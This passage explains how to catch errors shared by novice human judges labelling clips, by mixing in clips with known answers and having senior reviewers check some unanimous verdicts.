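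The surest way to detect a shared error is to mix in some clips whose right answers the designer already knows. The two novices in the example would score about 60% on these, and the expert 100%. The designer needs a fair number of them, because with 30 test clips, the estimated accuracy of a judge who is right 80% of the time can easily be off by 14 points. The clips also have to cover the misconception, so whoever chooses them needs to know where newcomers go wrong.

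An expert's time is probably better spent on these clips than only on those the judges disagree about. Senior reviewers, like those Sun and colleagues used for disputed recordings, would also have to check some unanimous verdicts to catch misconceptions the judges share.
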